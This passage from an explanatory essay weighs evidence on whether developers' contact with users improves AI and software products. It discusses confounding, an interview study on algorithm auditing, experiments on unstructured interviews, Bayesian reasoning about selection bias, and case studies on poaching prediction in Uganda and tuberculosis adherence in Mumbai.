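They also acknowledge that the correlation may not mean that contact caused success. A well-funded team can afford both good engineers and customer visits. Customers may be more willing to meet about a promising product than a bad one, and a team that is running late may cancel visits to save time. The managers also knew how each project had turned out, which could have affected what they remembered.

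Suppose there are 100 well-funded projects, of which 80% succeed, and 100 poorly funded ones, of which 40% succeed. Suppose also that close contact with customers makes no difference to success in either group. If 80 of the well-funded teams and 20 of the poorly funded teams have such contact, 72% of the projects with contact will succeed, compared with 48% of those without it, entirely because of the difference in funding.

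Later reviews have not removed this problem. In 2015, Muneera Bano and Didar Zowghi published a systematic review of 87 studies, from 1980 to 2012, of user involvement and system success. Involvement contributed positively in 52 studies and negatively in 12, and the other 23 were uncertain. The balance is encouraging, but counting studies gives a weak one as much weight as a strong one. If well-funded teams have more contact with users in most of the studies, combining them also can't separate the effect of contact from the effect of funding.

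A randomised experiment could avoid this problem by assigning some developers to meet the people affected by their product and others to work without such meetings, but none appears to have been published. Erra, Portnova and Scanniello ran a controlled experiment on a narrower question, whether people work out software requirements better face to face or by online chat. People in both groups could talk to each other, so the experiment doesn't show what happens without contact.

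An experiment on finished products would be expensive, because researchers would need about 90 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 70%. Studying developers' beliefs would be cheaper. Researchers could ask developers to estimate, for example, how many nurses read a chart before calling a doctor. They could then send a random half of the developers to a hospital, ask everyone again and compare the answers with a representative survey of nurses. This would show whether visits make beliefs more accurate, though not whether the product improves.

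### Learning something and getting others to act on it

An accurate belief about users doesn't help them if the developer who holds it can't change the product. A change usually requires a manager to approve the work and engineers to find the time, so a company can have excellent user research and still not act on it.

For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2023), Deng, Shen and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies who had asked users to help find harmful behaviour in AI products. Five said a major reason for involving users was to get direct quotes they could use to persuade colleagues. Three of the 12 worked on fairness on their own initiative, outside their official roles, so they may have had little other influence.

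One user researcher said the engineers were "pretty confident" about their model and rarely talked to user researchers. When the researcher brought them users' own words, the engineers became willing to talk. Another practitioner said that for business owners, "bad experiences and feedback from the users work way better than numbers".

Contact sometimes changed both what developers believed and what they did. One team was building a model to predict who would donate to an institution, using a database that a team member described as "full of rich white people". After speaking to past donors from minority backgrounds who were missing from the database, the team changed its definition of the problem and its plan for developing the model.

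These interviews can't show how common such motives are, because everyone in the sample had already chosen to involve users. They do show that a quote can persuade managers whether or not it is typical, so an employee who wants a particular change can pick the one user who supports it. Deng and colleagues report the opposite problem with majority votes among users, which can hide a harm that affects only a minority.

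At Duke, the developers made it easier to act on feedback by putting people with authority in regular contact with the tool's users. A committee of leaders from nursing, emergency medicine and information technology met every month to discuss problems staff had raised. After the first month, feedback from a small group of nurses led to several changes in how they used the tool, and a new version of the interface followed a month later. The hospital also created a full-time job working with clinicians, which many smaller organisations could not afford.

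### How vivid contact can make judgement worse

The strongest objection to direct contact is that it may make developers more confident and less accurate. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2012) tested this with students at Carnegie Mellon University in *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*. In the first experiment, 76 students each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and predicted that student's average grade for a term. They chose their own questions, though some groups could ask only questions with two possible answers. Before predicting, they saw the student's earlier grades and learned that these were the best statistical guide. Most also predicted the grades of a student they had not met, using only background information and earlier grades.

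In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of asking the questions. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual grades, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Prediction | Conducted an interview | Watched an interview |
|---|---|---|
| With an interview | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Without an interview | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Earlier grades alone | 0.65 | 0.37 |

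In the first experiment, the students' predictions accounted for about 37% of the variation in grades when made without an interview, but only 10% when made with one. Dana and colleagues call this dilution, meaning that irrelevant details led the students to make less use of good information. Interviews did no such harm in the second experiment, mainly because students there predicted poorly even without them. When the researchers pooled both experiments, predictions were still better without interviews.

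Some interviewees secretly gave meaningless answers, choosing yes or no by applying a fixed rule to the first letters of the last two words in each question. Interviewers who got these answers halfway through found the conversation just as informative as those who got honest answers did. In a third experiment, 57% of 169 students expected a completely random interview to produce better predictions than no interview.

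The interviewers in these experiments were students with no special training, and the first experiment involved only seven sets of grades, so a few unusual interviewees could have affected the correlations a lot. The students also had an excellent predictor, whereas a developer often visits a clinic because no such number exists or because the team doesn't know what to measure. The results are a good reason not to let a pleasant conversation override a reliable statistic, but a weaker reason to avoid visits altogether.

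Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | belief is true) / P(evidence | belief is false)

A meaningless answer is equally likely from a strong student and a weak one, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the answer should not change the odds that the student is strong. The students still found the answers useful because people are good at fitting almost anything into a story.

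The same rule shows why it matters who chooses the people a developer meets. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that 20% or 60% of teachers find an AI tutor too slow. She picks three teachers at random, and all three complain that it is. The chance of this is 21.6% if 60% of teachers find it too slow, but only 0.8% if 20% do. The first chance is 27 times the second, so she should now be 96% sure that the higher figure is right. If the school had introduced her to these teachers because they were known to complain, she would have heard the same three complaints whichever figure was right, and should still think the two equally likely.

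Small samples cause a different mistake. If a fault affects one clinic in ten, a developer who visits three clinics and happens to see it at one will probably overestimate how common it is, because a third of the clinics they visited had it.

Developers can also adopt their hosts' views. They depend on their hosts for access, eat lunch with them and may want them as customers. At Duke, clinicians helped define the problem, while patients' interests were represented mainly by an ethics board and the clinicians who treated them. Patients might have had different priorities, as the migraine patients did.

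Hosts' knowledge also depends on where they have been. Perrault and colleagues worked with rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, who could record snares only where they had patrolled. The researchers' model predicted heavy poaching in two areas that rangers seldom visited. When rangers went there, they found three sets of snares in a month, a better result than in 91% of earlier months. Those snares might have stayed in place if the researchers had adopted the rangers' habits.

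### From a conversation to a test

The best reply to the objection is to use contact and data for different purposes. Developers can use conversations and visits to find hypotheses and missing variables, then test them on data that represent everyone the system affects. One nurse's story is worth checking even when it is weak evidence.

Perrault and colleagues describe a tuberculosis project in Mumbai that shows why both steps are necessary. Patients have to take medicine for months, and many can now report each dose electronically. Health workers see missed doses on a dashboard and decide whom to contact. The researchers wanted to predict who would miss more doses, but the data did not include the health workers' interventions.

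Suppose 100 patients miss four doses in a week, and 100 others miss two. In the following week, 80 of the first group take all their medicine, compared with 60 of the second. A model trained on these records would predict lower risk for patients who miss more doses. Health workers who relied on its predictions could then overlook the patients who most need their help.

The developer first asks a health worker what happened. She says that she visits everyone who misses four doses but has no time to visit those who miss two. These visits are missing from the developer's data and may explain the better results. But other workers may follow different rules or achieve less when they visit.

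For the second step, the developer takes a random sample of 400 patients from across the city who have missed four doses, and asks their health workers to record every visit. Because of staff shortages, the workers reach only 320. Of these, 256 (80%) take all their medicine the following week, compared with 24 (30%) of the 80 whom nobody visits. The gap is 50 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39 to 61, so the hypothesis has passed a serious test.

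The developer still can't attribute the whole gap to the visits. Workers may have failed to reach patients who had moved or were avoiding treatment, and those patients might have missed doses anyway. If there are too few staff to visit everyone, the office could visit patients in random order and compare those visited early with those still waiting. If both groups did equally well, the developer would have to give up the health worker's explanation.

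In the actual project, the researchers accounted for the unrecorded interventions by assuming that health workers followed known rules. On data from Mumbai's tuberculosis office, their model identified 21% more high-risk patients and caught 76% more missed doses than the rules of thumb then in use. These results don't show that patients' health improved, and they depend on health workers having followed the assumed rules.

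The researchers also trained a model to choose the patients an intervention was most likely to help. It predicted missed doses less accurately than the other model but increased the number of successful interventions by about 15%, so a team that compared the two only on accuracy would have kept the less useful one.
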